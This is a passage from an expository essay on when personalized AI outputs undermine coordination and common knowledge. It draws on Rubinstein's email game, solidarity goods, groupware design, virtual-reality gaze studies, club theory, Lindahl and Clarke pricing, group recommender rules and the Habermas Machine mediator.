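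3. *Dev has received the email, but nothing since his computer confirmed it.* His confirmation is slightly more likely to have got lost than Ana's reply to it. If it did, Ana is in the position described in step 2 and prepares for Wednesday, so Dev does too.

The same reasoning applies to every further message. Even after twenty confirmations, when both know about the rival and each knows that the other knows, both still prepare for Wednesday.

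Real colleagues would probably switch to Friday after one or two confirmations. The argument assumes that Ana and Dev reason perfectly and that this is common knowledge. Without that assumption, they can coordinate on Friday. Confirmations are therefore more useful in an office than in Rubinstein's game, but telling everyone together is still more direct. Talking in small groups has a similar weakness. According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's conclusion also holds for more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

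Putting the shared list of decisions in all four of the colleagues' meeting summaries ensures that everyone has it. To rely on the list, each colleague also has to know that the other summaries contain it.

### Things that are worth more when others have them

Sometimes people want the same version even if they have nothing to coordinate. In *Solidarity in Consumption* (2000), Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit call something a *solidarity good* if its value rises with the number of people enjoying it. Many viewers value a televised championship match more because others are watching. They can discuss it at work the next day, and some like knowing they are part of a large audience. By contrast, a cup of coffee may be just as good whoever else is drinking one, and a remote beach house loses value if others build beside it.

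People can share a solidarity good without receiving the same object. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit give the example of a drink at the end of a conference, where everyone has their own glass. Individual versions can preserve the value of sharing if they stay the same in the respect that people care about. Two viewers who watch a film with subtitles in different languages still have the same film to talk about, but they may not if an AI system generates a different ending for each of them.

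#### Five viewers and one series

Ana, Bruno, Chloe, Dev and Emil follow a series that an AI system can tailor to each viewer. Each viewer values their own version at 10 points. The common version is worth 7, plus 1 for each of the other four who also has it.

| Others with the common version | Value of the common version | Value of one's own version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
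| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 11 | 10 |

Each of the five viewers gets 11 if they all watch the common version and 10 if they all watch their own. Everyone prefers to share, but nobody gains by switching alone from either arrangement. A viewer who leaves the common version drops from 11 to 10, and one who switches to it while the others watch their own drops from 10 to 7.

Any combination of versions is possible here, but people care about more than their own version, so the proof that individual versions are best for everyone does not apply. Moving all five from the common version to their own would make all of them worse off. This is the reverse of the Pareto improvement that Gârbacea expects from personalization.

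A developer who tests one person at a time could easily miss the loss, because such tests favour whichever arrangement is already in place. Suppose everyone has their own version and the developer gives the common one to Ana alone. Her score falls by 3 points, and the developer concludes that personalization works. If everyone starts with the common version and only Ana gets her own, her score falls by 1 point, and the developer concludes that the common version is better. To find out which arrangement is better, the developer has to switch the whole group.

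Viewers choosing for themselves face a similar difficulty. If Ana thinks each of the others will choose the common version with probability $r$, she expects that version to be worth $7 + 4r$ to her. That is more than the 10 she gets from her own version only if $r$ is above 75%. She may be only 70% sure of each of them and so choose her own version, even though all five would rather share.

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe the same problem with two people who could get up to watch a full moon. Watching together is worth 5 to each, sleeping 4 and watching alone 3. A cautious person sleeps, because that guarantees 4, so both may sleep even though they would have enjoyed watching together more. Two people can solve this with a short conversation. A large population can solve it with a public announcement, as when a government declares a holiday. The announcement needs little enforcement,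 because once people expect others to join in, they want to join in too.

The system could make the common version the default and tell all five viewers that it has done so. They could still switch to their own versions, but each would have a reason to expect others to watch the common one.

#### When one person's version improves

A better version for one person can break up an arrangement that the others prefer. Suppose the system gets better at tailoring the series to Ana, and her own version is now worth 12. She gains 1 point by leaving the common version, but the other four each lose 1, so the group's total falls from 55 to 52. The remaining four get 10 each, no more than they would get from their own versions. If one of them also leaves, the last three get only 9 each and have a reason to leave too.

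If the value of each person's own version rises to 12, the conflict disappears, because all five do better separately than with the common version at 11. Sharing is not automatically worth protecting, and its value varies from person to person. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit note that a faculty lounge may be a solidarity good for someone who likes it crowded and the opposite for someone who wants to be alone. They also warn that people who benefit from others' participation may pressure those others to take part. If Ana dislikes the common version enough, the others' enjoyment of her company is a weak reason to take her own version away.

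### What software designers learned from shared screens

Designers of software for group work faced this trade-off in the 1980s. *WYSIWIS Revised* (Stefik, Bobrow and colleagues, 1987) describes Colab, an experimental meeting room at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto where two to six people sat at networked computers. Its tools started from the principle "what you see is what I see", modelled on a chalkboard. Applied strictly, this means that everyone sees the same image on their screen and can see where anyone else is pointing.

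The strict rule quickly caused trouble. When several people worked at once, their moving cursors distracted everyone. In a tool for organizing ideas, participants could close a window they did not need, but it reappeared whenever somebody else changed its contents. If one person moved or enlarged a shared window, it changed on every screen and sometimes covered another person's private work. Stefik and colleagues concluded that the principle was crucial but too inflexible, and relaxed it in four ways:

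| Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|
| People share everything on the screen | They share some windows and pointers and keep others private |
| Changes appear on every screen immediately | Text appears on other screens once its writer has finished entering it |
| The whole group shares | A few people can share a pointer among themselves |
| All the images are identical | A window can be full size on one screen and tiny on another |

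They also proposed a special pointer for participants who needed everyone's attention. It opened the relevant window at full size on every screen, so the group could work separately most of the time and still look at one thing together when it mattered.

These lessons come from the designers' experience with their own tools, so they are more useful for explaining the problems than for measuring them. In *Design for conversation*, Tatar, Foster and Bobrow (1991) later examined why communication broke down among users of the tool for organizing ideas. They found that users had trouble coordinating what they said and did, and traced many of the communication problems to a mistaken model of conversation built into the software.

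*Effects of Awareness Support on Groupware Usability* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 1998) tested whether people can keep separate views if they know more about what their partner is doing. Twenty pairs built and repaired pipelines in a workspace four times as wide and as high as the screen. Partners could talk to each other and scroll independently. Each screen had a small map of the whole workspace. The basic map showed users only their own position. The enhanced map also showed which area their partner was viewing, both partners' cursors, and objects as they moved.

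Ten pairs started with each map. The enhanced map made pairs about 25% faster at two of the three tasks. In one, a partner with a list of joints led the other to each joint for welding. With the basic map, leaders had to describe each place in words, while with the enhanced map the welder could follow them. In the other, a partner who could see only the small map directed the other's movements, and the enhanced map showed mistakes as they happened. The extra information made no difference to the third task, copying a structure piece by piece, because pairs could already show each other a piece by dropping it. After trying both maps, all 38 participants who answered preferred the enhanced one.

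The pairs kept their separate views and lost less time coordinating them, which is encouraging for individual versions. But Gutwin and Greenberg chose tasks in which location mattered, and both partners saw parts of the same workspace. Two AI-written summaries may not have matching parts, and telling Ana that Dev is reading his third paragraph is little use if her copy has no corresponding passage.

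### A speaker who looks at every listener at once

In a physical room, a speaker's gaze is rival, so if Ana looks at Chloe 65% of the time, she can look at Dev for at most 35%. Bailenson explains in *Transformed Social Interaction in Collaborative Virtual Environments* how virtual reality removes this limit. Sensors track each person's movements, and every participant's computer uses the data to draw its own picture of the room. The software can show Ana facing Chloe in Chloe's picture and facing Dev in Dev's. It can also give each of twenty students the seat directly in front of the blackboard, with the other nineteen appearing to sit behind.

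Three experiments tested the effect of individual gaze. In each, a presenter read a passage to two listeners of the same sex as the presenter, and all three wore headsets. Sometimes the listeners saw the presenter's real head movements, and at other times each listener saw the presenter looking straight at them the whole time.

Bailenson reports in a summary of the experiments that no listener detected the artificial gaze. Listeners looked back at the presenter more often when they received it, and the passage persuaded them more, with a larger effect on women than on men. In *Transformed social interaction augmented gaze and social influence* (Bailenson, Beall and colleagues, 2005), women agreed more with the passage under the artificial gaze than under the other conditions.

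The listeners had no task to do together, so the experiments can't show whether individual gaze harms coordination. It could, though. Suppose the four colleagues meet in such a room and Ana asks, "Can you call the printer?" Chloe and Dev each see Ana looking at them and believe she is not looking at the other, so both may call the printer. In a physical room, both would have known from Ana's look that the request was for Chloe. Bailenson, Beall and colleagues (2004), in *Transformed Social Interaction*, recognized that a look directed at one person also carries a message to third parties.

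The designer could limit artificial gaze to lectures and show real gaze whenever people have to take turns or divide up work. Telling participants about the artificial gaze would also help, since the listeners in the experiments did not notice it. But if Chloe knows that Ana seems to look at everyone, she can no longer use Ana's gaze to tell whom Ana means.

Individual versions also don't necessarily benefit the people who receive them. Persuasion served the presenter, and a listener who agrees with a passage because of a simulated look has not obviously gained anything.

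### Shared standards and shared facts

Many people use AI systems to learn about the world, so some researchers worry about how a society is affected when its members get different answers. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, list polarization and a breakdown of "shared social cohesion" among the risks of personalized language models. They argue partly by analogy with social media and do not rank the risks by likelihood or severity.

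Gârbacea considers a related objection that if every user's model behaves differently, people no longer know what to expect from it, and regulators find it harder to audit or hold anyone accountable. She replies that individual versions can still meet common standards, because her scheme varies style and emphasis but not accuracy or safety. An auditor could still check every version against the same requirements.

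Her reply deals well with a model that tells one user vaccines are safe and another that they are dangerous. It works less well when all the versions are accurate. Suppose five tenants receive notice of a rent rise. They can challenge it if at least four sign a letter by Friday, but anyone who signs a letter that fails may annoy the landlord for nothing. Each tenant asks a personal assistant what to do. The busy tenant's assistant emphasizes the deadline, while the assistant of a tenant who likes detail emphasizes the legal grounds, and a cautious tenant's assistant emphasizes the risk. All five answers correctly state the four-signature rule.

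Every tenant now knows the rule, but none knows whether the others do. All five may decide not to sign, and an audit of the five answers would find no error. A plain notice in the entrance hall, where tenants would see one another reading it, might have led to a signed letter by Friday.

The residents of a city can't all knock on each other's doors, as five tenants can, so they depend more on sources that they know others are following. In discussing filter bubbles, Gârbacea acknowledges that if everyone relies on a differently personalized system, "shared reality and common knowledge may erode". She proposes that developers require personalized systems to expose users to diverse viewpoints. That could stop a user from hearing only one side, but two users could each receive a varied selection and still see little of the same material.

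She also points to the opposite danger, citing a study in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after extensive use of language models. If models trained on pooled preferences make people's opinions more alike, giving everyone the same answer has a drawback too. But common knowledge does not require agreement. The tenants could all know what the law allows, know that the others know it, and still disagree about whether to sign.

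How much common knowledge personalization destroys depends on what it replaces. An ordinary chatbot already answers people in private, but a tenant who asks it a question can assume that a neighbour who asked the same thing would get a similar answer. That assumption becomes less reliable when answers depend on each user's profile. The loss is larger when a personal assistant replaces a local newspaper or a public meeting.

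Gârbacea's principle could cover these cases if developers applied it more widely. She lets emphasis vary because it mainly affects the user, but what an assistant emphasizes to one tenant affects whether the others can count on that tenant's signature. When people have to act together, the behaviours that stay the same should include giving everyone the facts they need for the joint decision and telling them that everyone is receiving those facts. The length of the legal background can still vary from tenant to tenant.

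To test whether individual answers work for a group, researchers would have to give some groups individual answers and others a common answer containing the same facts, then set them a task that members can complete only together. Grading one person's answer at a time will not show this. Researchers could also tell some of the groups with individual answers exactly which facts all the members had received, which would help separate the effect of different wording from the effect of not knowing what the others know.

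## What can still be divided when one version must serve many

A group that cannot have a version for every member may still be able to split into smaller groups that each share one. If it has to stay together, its members can pay different amounts for the version they share, and they can agree on how to choose it before they know who will get their way.

### Fewer versions than people

Six customers want printed instructions for the launch team's product, and their ideal lengths are 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 pages. Each customer loses one point for every page by which the instructions miss their ideal. Somebody also has to write, check and print each version, which costs 3 points. If $a_i$ is customer $i$'s ideal length and $W$ the set of versions, the total cost is

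$$\sum_i \min_{y \in W} |y - a_i| + 3|W|,$$

where $|W|$ is the number of versions and the minimum means that each customer takes whichever version suits them best.

| Number of versions | Best lengths in pages | Customers' losses | Cost of the versions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything from 3 to 10 | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 and 11 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | For example 2, 10 and 12 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
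| 6 | Each customer's own ideal | 0 | 18 | 18 |

Two versions are best, and would still be best if each version cost anything between 1 and 23 points, because the second saves the customers 23 points and each one after that saves only 1. If a version cost less than 1 point, as a digital copy might, all six customers should have their own.

The idea of serving each person with the best of a few options comes from the theory of elections. Chamberlin and Courant (1983), in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*, proposed a rule for electing a committee that represents its voters as well as possible. Each voter's representative is the committee member that voter ranks highest. The rule adds up the Borda points that voters give to their own representatives and picks the committee of $k$ members with the highest total. If the members are versions instead of people, the rule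 picks the best $k$ versions for a group. Lu and Boutilier, in *Budgeted Social Choice*, use a budget to limit the number of options, so that one framework covers everything from a single choice for all to a recommendation for each person.

Offering a few versions instead of one can still leave somebody worse off. Suppose a seventh customer wants 4 pages. The best common version is then 4 pages. With two versions, the short one is best at 2 or 3 pages and the long one at 11, so the seventh customer gets instructions that are a little too short. The total cost for the seven falls from 30 to 12, but this is not a Pareto improvement, because the seventh customer is worse off.

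#### Clubs and towns

In "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965), the economist James Buchanan asked how many people should share a good. He wanted to close what he called "the awesome Samuelson gap" between purely private and purely public goods. The best club for a purely private good is one person or household, while there is no reason to exclude anyone from a purely public good. Most shared things fall in between, and the usual example is a swimming pool.

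Suppose a pool costs 900 euros a season, which its $s$ members divide equally, and each member puts up with crowding worth 1 euro for every person in the club. The cost to each member is

$$\frac{900}{s} + s.$$

This comes to 100 euros each with either 10 members, mostly for the pool itself, or 90, mostly because of crowding. It is lowest with 30 members, at 60 euros each, so 90 swimmers would do best with three pools. A real club can also build a bigger pool, which costs more but is less crowded. Essential Scholars (2023) explains that Buchanan therefore worked out the size of the pool and the number of members together.

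Buchanan noticed that people in rich communities own private pools, while people in poorer communities organize shared ones. The number of people who share something can therefore depend on what they can afford, even when the thing is the same. This applies to the instructions too, since more versions would be justified if checking them took fewer resources.

His model assumes that the members of a club have the same tastes. Ninety similar swimmers could use it to decide how many pools to build, but it does not help 30 swimmers who disagree about the temperature of the water. They have to sort themselves by taste, as Tiebout (1956) described in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*. Families with children may look for a town that spends heavily on schools, while others want one with a municipal golf course. If there are enough towns with different taxes and services, people can move to the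 one that suits them, and by moving they reveal what they want.

The conclusion depends on demanding assumptions. People can move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. Tiebout supposes that they live on dividends, so they need not live near a job. One town's services do not affect its neighbours. Towns also have a best size, as clubs do. In Tiebout's example, the 13,000 people in a town want a 500-yard beach. If the beach is 600 yards long, the town can't double its population, and people who arrive too late have to settle for their next-best town.

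Tiebout also considered an extreme case with an unlimited number of towns and no savings from sharing. Each person could then find a town that fitted them exactly, and there might be as many towns as people. He called this solution "trite", since it makes each person their own municipal government. It corresponds to splitting an AI output completely.

*The Distance between Buchanan's "An Economic Theory of Clubs" and Tiebout's "A Pure Theory of Local Public Expenditures"* argues that the two theories differ more than economists suppose when they treat Buchanan's as a formal version of Tiebout's, as they often do. Buchanan thought that mobility caused inefficiency, and he did not expect it to produce groups of similar people. The pool example suggests one reason to worry about mobility, which is that members have no reason to consider how their leaving affects the others' costs. If one of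 only 20 members leaves for a warmer pool, the cost to each of the other 19 rises from 65 euros to about 66.40.

#### Separate AI systems for separate groups

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, discusses whether groups that disagree should have separate AI systems. It compares the decision to a group choosing a restaurant. If the disagreement is strong, it can make sense for the group to split up, with each part going to its favourite, rather than take a minority somewhere it really dislikes. People can also switch AI models much more easily than they can move to another town.

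Developers could form the groups before collecting feedback, for example by building one system for each country. Or they could collect feedback first and then group people who gave similar answers, which is closer to the two sets of instructions. People who are badly served by an existing system could also pool their resources and build their own.

The paper gives three reasons for caution about separate systems. They may divide people who had no need to be apart, as when friends who wanted to spend an evening together end up in two restaurants. They may also not fit how a society is organized. For example, the US federal government might want a single system that affects every citizen, and adopting two "would be tantamount to splitting the country in two". Finally, unlike diners in two restaurants, the systems may have to deal with one another, and they may come into conflict if their goals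 differ.

Tiebout's argument has the same limit. He accepted Samuelson's analysis for federal spending and claimed only that it need not apply to local spending, where people can choose a different town. People can't avoid a national decision by moving to another town. Similarly, installing a different AI system doesn't help them if the government's system still decides their case.

#### Several statements in one document

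Some joint outputs have room for more than one version. A report on public opinion goes to all its readers in the same form, but it can print several opposing statements, so that most readers find their own view in it. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, developed a method for writing such a set, which they call a slate. They tried it on 100 Americans' opinions about abortion policy:

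1. The participants explained their views in their own words and rated five example statements.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, used these answers to predict how each participant would rate any new statement.
3. The model also wrote candidate statements for clusters of participants with similar views. The system looked for a statement that at least 20 people would rate highly, by comparing the 20th-highest predicted rating for each candidate.
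4. It assigned the winning statement to 20 people who were predicted to like it most, set those people aside, and repeated the process with the rest until it had five statements.

If the model's predictions and statements were perfect, the slate would have a property that Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. Here, 20 people are enough to deserve a statement, so the property means that no 20 people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their assigned statements below that level.

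Three of the five statements supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. The researchers then showed the slate to 100 new people and matched 20 of them to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

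A simpler method achieved much of this success. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements, 78 people felt excellently or exceptionally represented and three felt less than well represented. The elaborate method's advantage was clearer when the researchers searched for the largest group with grounds to complain, meaning that its members all rated some statement from the other slate at or above a certain level and their assigned statement below it. That group had five members for the elaborate method's slate and nine for the simpler one's. Both are well below the 20 needed to break the rule, though the test covered only the statements on the two slates.

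A slate can also mislead readers about how common each view is. In an example from Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length, one for each opinion, would satisfy a rule that required only a good statement for everyone, but a reader might conclude that the group was evenly divided. Boehmer and colleagues therefore set a total word count for the slate and let each group control a share proportional to its size, so the majority's view gets nine-tenths of the space.

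They tested this on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. For the drug reviews, 80 people shared 160 words, or two words each. People's average scores for their assigned statements ranged from 3.39 to 3.87 out of 6 across the four datasets, compared with 2.54 to 3.28 for four simpler methods. GPT-4o estimated these scores from what people had written, so they are weaker evidence than the ratings from the abortion survey. On the dataset of obesity drug reviews, the lead over two of the simpler methods could have been due to chance.

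### One version at different prices

*Retrospectives*, an article on the history of Buchanan's theory, explains that he also wrote about clubs because he wanted an economics in which no outside observer has to read people's utilities or add them up. Clubs were a way to let each person pay exactly what they wanted to pay for a shared good. The older idea of individual prices for public goods comes from the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, who proposed it in 1919.

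Shoppers all face the same price for bread, and each decides how many loaves to buy. Lindahl reversed this for public goods, so that everyone gets the same quantity and each person pays a different price for it.

Suppose Ana and Dev want a human interpreter to join some of their meetings, at 60 euros an hour. They both benefit from every hour. The $X$th hour in a month is worth $80 - 10X$ euros to Ana and $40 - 10X$ euros to Dev, treating $X$ as a quantity they can vary smoothly. How many hours should they book? Samuelson's answer was to add up what one more hour is worth to everybody and compare the sum with what it costs. At the best quantity, the two are equal:

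$$MB_1(X) + MB_2(X) + \dots + MB_n(X) = MC(X).$$

Here $MB_i$ is the marginal benefit to person $i$, the value to them of a little more, and $MC$ is the marginal cost. This equation is called the Samuelson condition. For Ana and Dev, it becomes $(80 - 10X) + (40 - 10X) = 60$, so they should book 3 hours.

If they split the price equally, at 30 euros an hour each, they will disagree about the number of hours. Ana would like 5 hours and Dev only 1, because that is where another hour is worth 30 euros to each of them. Lindahl would charge Ana 50 euros an hour and Dev 10, which is what the third hour is worth to each. Both would still get the same number of hours, but at those prices they both want 3, so neither would change it.

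#### An improvement worth more to some than to others

Many shared improvements can only be made or not made. Suppose soundproofing the meeting room costs €600 and is worth €600 to Chloe, €200 to Ana and €100 to Dev. The total value is €900, more than the cost, so the soundproofing is worth having. The three still have to decide who pays for it.

| | Value | Equal share | Gain or loss | Proportional share | Gain |
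|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe | 6 | 2 | +4 | 4 | +2 |
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4/3 | +2/3 |
| Dev | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2/3 | +1/3 |

If the three split the cost equally, Dev pays 2 for something worth 1 to him, so he has good reason to vote against it. If each pays in proportion to what they gain, all three are better off, so individual prices can produce a Pareto improvement even when everyone must share one version.

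But the soundproofing is worth 3 more than it costs, so many other ways to divide the cost also leave nobody worse off. Chloe could pay the whole 6, for example, and be no worse off, while Ana and Dev gain 2 and 1. Someone still has to decide how to share the surplus, which is a smaller version of the conflict that the prices were supposed to remove.

Some shared outputs also harm people. Tiebout quotes Samuelson's remark that "one man's circus may be another man's poison". Someone made worse off by the circus would need a negative price, meaning compensation. Chloe could in principle pay Ana to accept a Friday launch, but a team might well dislike payments between colleagues more than launching on the wrong date.

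#### Why people might not tell the truth

Lindahl's prices depend on what people say the good is worth to them, and each person pays less by saying less. If Ana claims the soundproofing is worth nothing to her, the reported total is still 7, so the team goes ahead, and Ana enjoys the quiet without paying. But if Dev does the same and Chloe says 5 instead of 6, the reported total is 5, and the team gives up soundproofing that would have made all of them better off. Tiebout thought sorting between towns could avoid this problem, because people who move have to live with the taxes and services they choose.

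The economist Edward Clarke proposed a different solution in 1971, a payment rule that removes the reason to lie. It works like this for the soundproofing:

1. The team fixes the cost shares in advance, for instance at 2 each. Nothing that people report later can change these.
2. Everyone reports what they would gain or lose after paying their share. The honest answers are +4 for Chloe, 0 for Ana and −1 for Dev. The sum is +3, so the team goes ahead.
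3. The team then repeats the sum without each person in turn. If leaving somebody out would reverse the decision, that person pays an extra charge equal to what the decision costs the others.

Without Chloe, the sum would be −1 and the team would not go ahead. Her report changed the decision and left the other two worse off by a combined 1, so she pays a charge of 1 and still gains 3 overall. Leaving out either Ana or Dev would not change the decision, so neither pays.

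Dev can't do better by exaggerating. If he reports −5, the sum is −1 and the team drops the plan. But because his report changed the decision and cost Chloe 4, he has to pay 4 to avoid a loss of 1. Chloe can't reduce her charge by reporting a smaller gain either, because its size depends only on what the others reported.

The rule makes people tell the truth but does not compensate the losers, so Dev still loses 1. The team can't fix this by giving him Chloe's charge, because he could then report a loss of 3 instead of 1. The plan would still go ahead, Chloe's charge would rise to 3, and Dev would collect it. So the money has to go to someone outside the group, and the group loses it. The rule also depends on people acting alone. If Ana and Dev both report −10, the team drops the plan and neither pays anything, because leaving out just one of them would not have changed the decision. Because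 everyone states their wishes in money, richer people can more easily get their way.

### Choosing one version openly

Often a group can neither split up nor sensibly pay one another, so it has to choose one version. Suppose the assistant needs one picture for the meeting room's wall screen, and Ana, Chloe and Dev rate three candidates from 0 to 10. The assistant could pick the picture with the highest average rating, the highest median (middle) rating, or the highest minimum rating. Designers of group recommendation systems call the last rule least misery.

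| Picture | Ana | Chloe | Dev | Average | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 10 | 7 | 4 | **7.0** | 7 | 4 |
| Forest | 1 | 8 | 8 | 5.7 | **8** | 1 |
| Plain blue | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.7 | 6 | **5** |

The average selects the harbour, because Ana loves it and Dev only mildly dislikes it. The median selects the forest, which Chloe and Dev prefer, regardless of how much Ana hates it. Least misery selects a blue screen that is nobody's favourite. If the pictures were for their own laptops, Ana could have the harbour and the other two the forest, and it wouldn't matter which rule anyone preferred. On a shared screen, they have to choose a rule, and that choice favours some of them over others.

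The group should settle on a rule before anyone rates the pictures, because afterwards everybody can work out which rule would give them what they want.

Designers of group recommendation systems have faced this choice for decades. PolyLens, a 2001 film recommender for small groups, gave each film the lowest rating it predicted for any member, on the view that one miserable viewer can spoil the evening. MusicFX instead gave extra weight to strong likes. In a study published in 2004, the computer scientist Judith Masthoff showed people the ratings of three imaginary viewers and asked what the three should watch together. Many tried to be fair and to avoid programmes that one of the viewers would hate, which suggests that a plain average leaves out something people care about. Because the viewers were imaginary, though, these answers are better evidence of what looks fair from outside than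 of what makes a real group happy.

#### Rules that reward false ratings

The rules also differ in how easily one person can manipulate them. Under least misery, Dev can get his favourite, the forest, by rating the harbour and the plain blue screen 0. The forest then wins because its lowest rating is 1, even though Ana can't stand it.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues give an example in which three evaluators rate a chatbot's answer. Two rate it 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the system averages the ratings, an honest 3 gives a result of 5, but a false 0 lowers the result to 4, which is closer to what the third evaluator wants. The median is 6 in both cases, and no evaluator can move a median closer to their own opinion by lying. This protection applies to rating a single answer, but when a group chooses among three or more options, every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards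 a false vote, as Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s.

Whoever writes the list of options can also affect the result. In another of the paper's examples, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options and its supporters split equally between them, the Indian restaurant wins with the most first choices. This matters for AI systems that write the options themselves, because language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Some voting rules are not affected by this problem, including one by Markus Schulze that is now part of a well-known AI mediator.

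#### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the mediator, the Habermas Machine, which writes one statement for a group that disagrees about a social or political question. Each participant first writes an opinion. One language model then drafts candidate statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule called the Schulze method to pick a winner. The participants then criticize the winning statement, and the system uses their comments to revise it.

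The experiments involved 5,734 people. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's summary, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases and rated them as more informative, clear and unbiased. This preference is modest, but Tessler et al. saw the main promise in mediation that is quick, fair and available to many groups, more than in beating human mediators.

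Groups were also less divided after using the machine, but not after simply sharing opinions with one another. According to the Harvard summary, the results also held in a citizens' assembly, a group chosen to reflect the country's population. So the process seems to have changed some people's minds as well as produced wording they could all accept. This matters because the rules for choosing a picture treat people's preferences as fixed. If discussion brings those preferences closer together, everyone gives up less by accepting a common version.

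An AI mediator also has to weigh majority views against minority ones. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the AI's first statements weighted the two in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after a round of criticism gave minorities more than their share. People approved of the revised statements more, even allowing for the extra time and effort they had spent. A designer might therefore welcome the change, though a member of the majority could fairly ask who had decided on it.

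Critics have mostly accepted the findings but objected to the machine's purpose. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several other objections. Volpe argues that a system built to maximize agreement may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that a system's optimization target, training data and aggregation method all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for.

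Participants' time is also a practical limit. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save people time, but they might miss the discussion that seems to have brought the groups closer together.

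Volpe's objection is easier to meet when a group only wants to record what its members think. The group can publish a slate of conflicting statements, as Fish and colleagues did on abortion. Nobody then has to agree to a compromise, although a legislature that reads the slate still has to pass one law.
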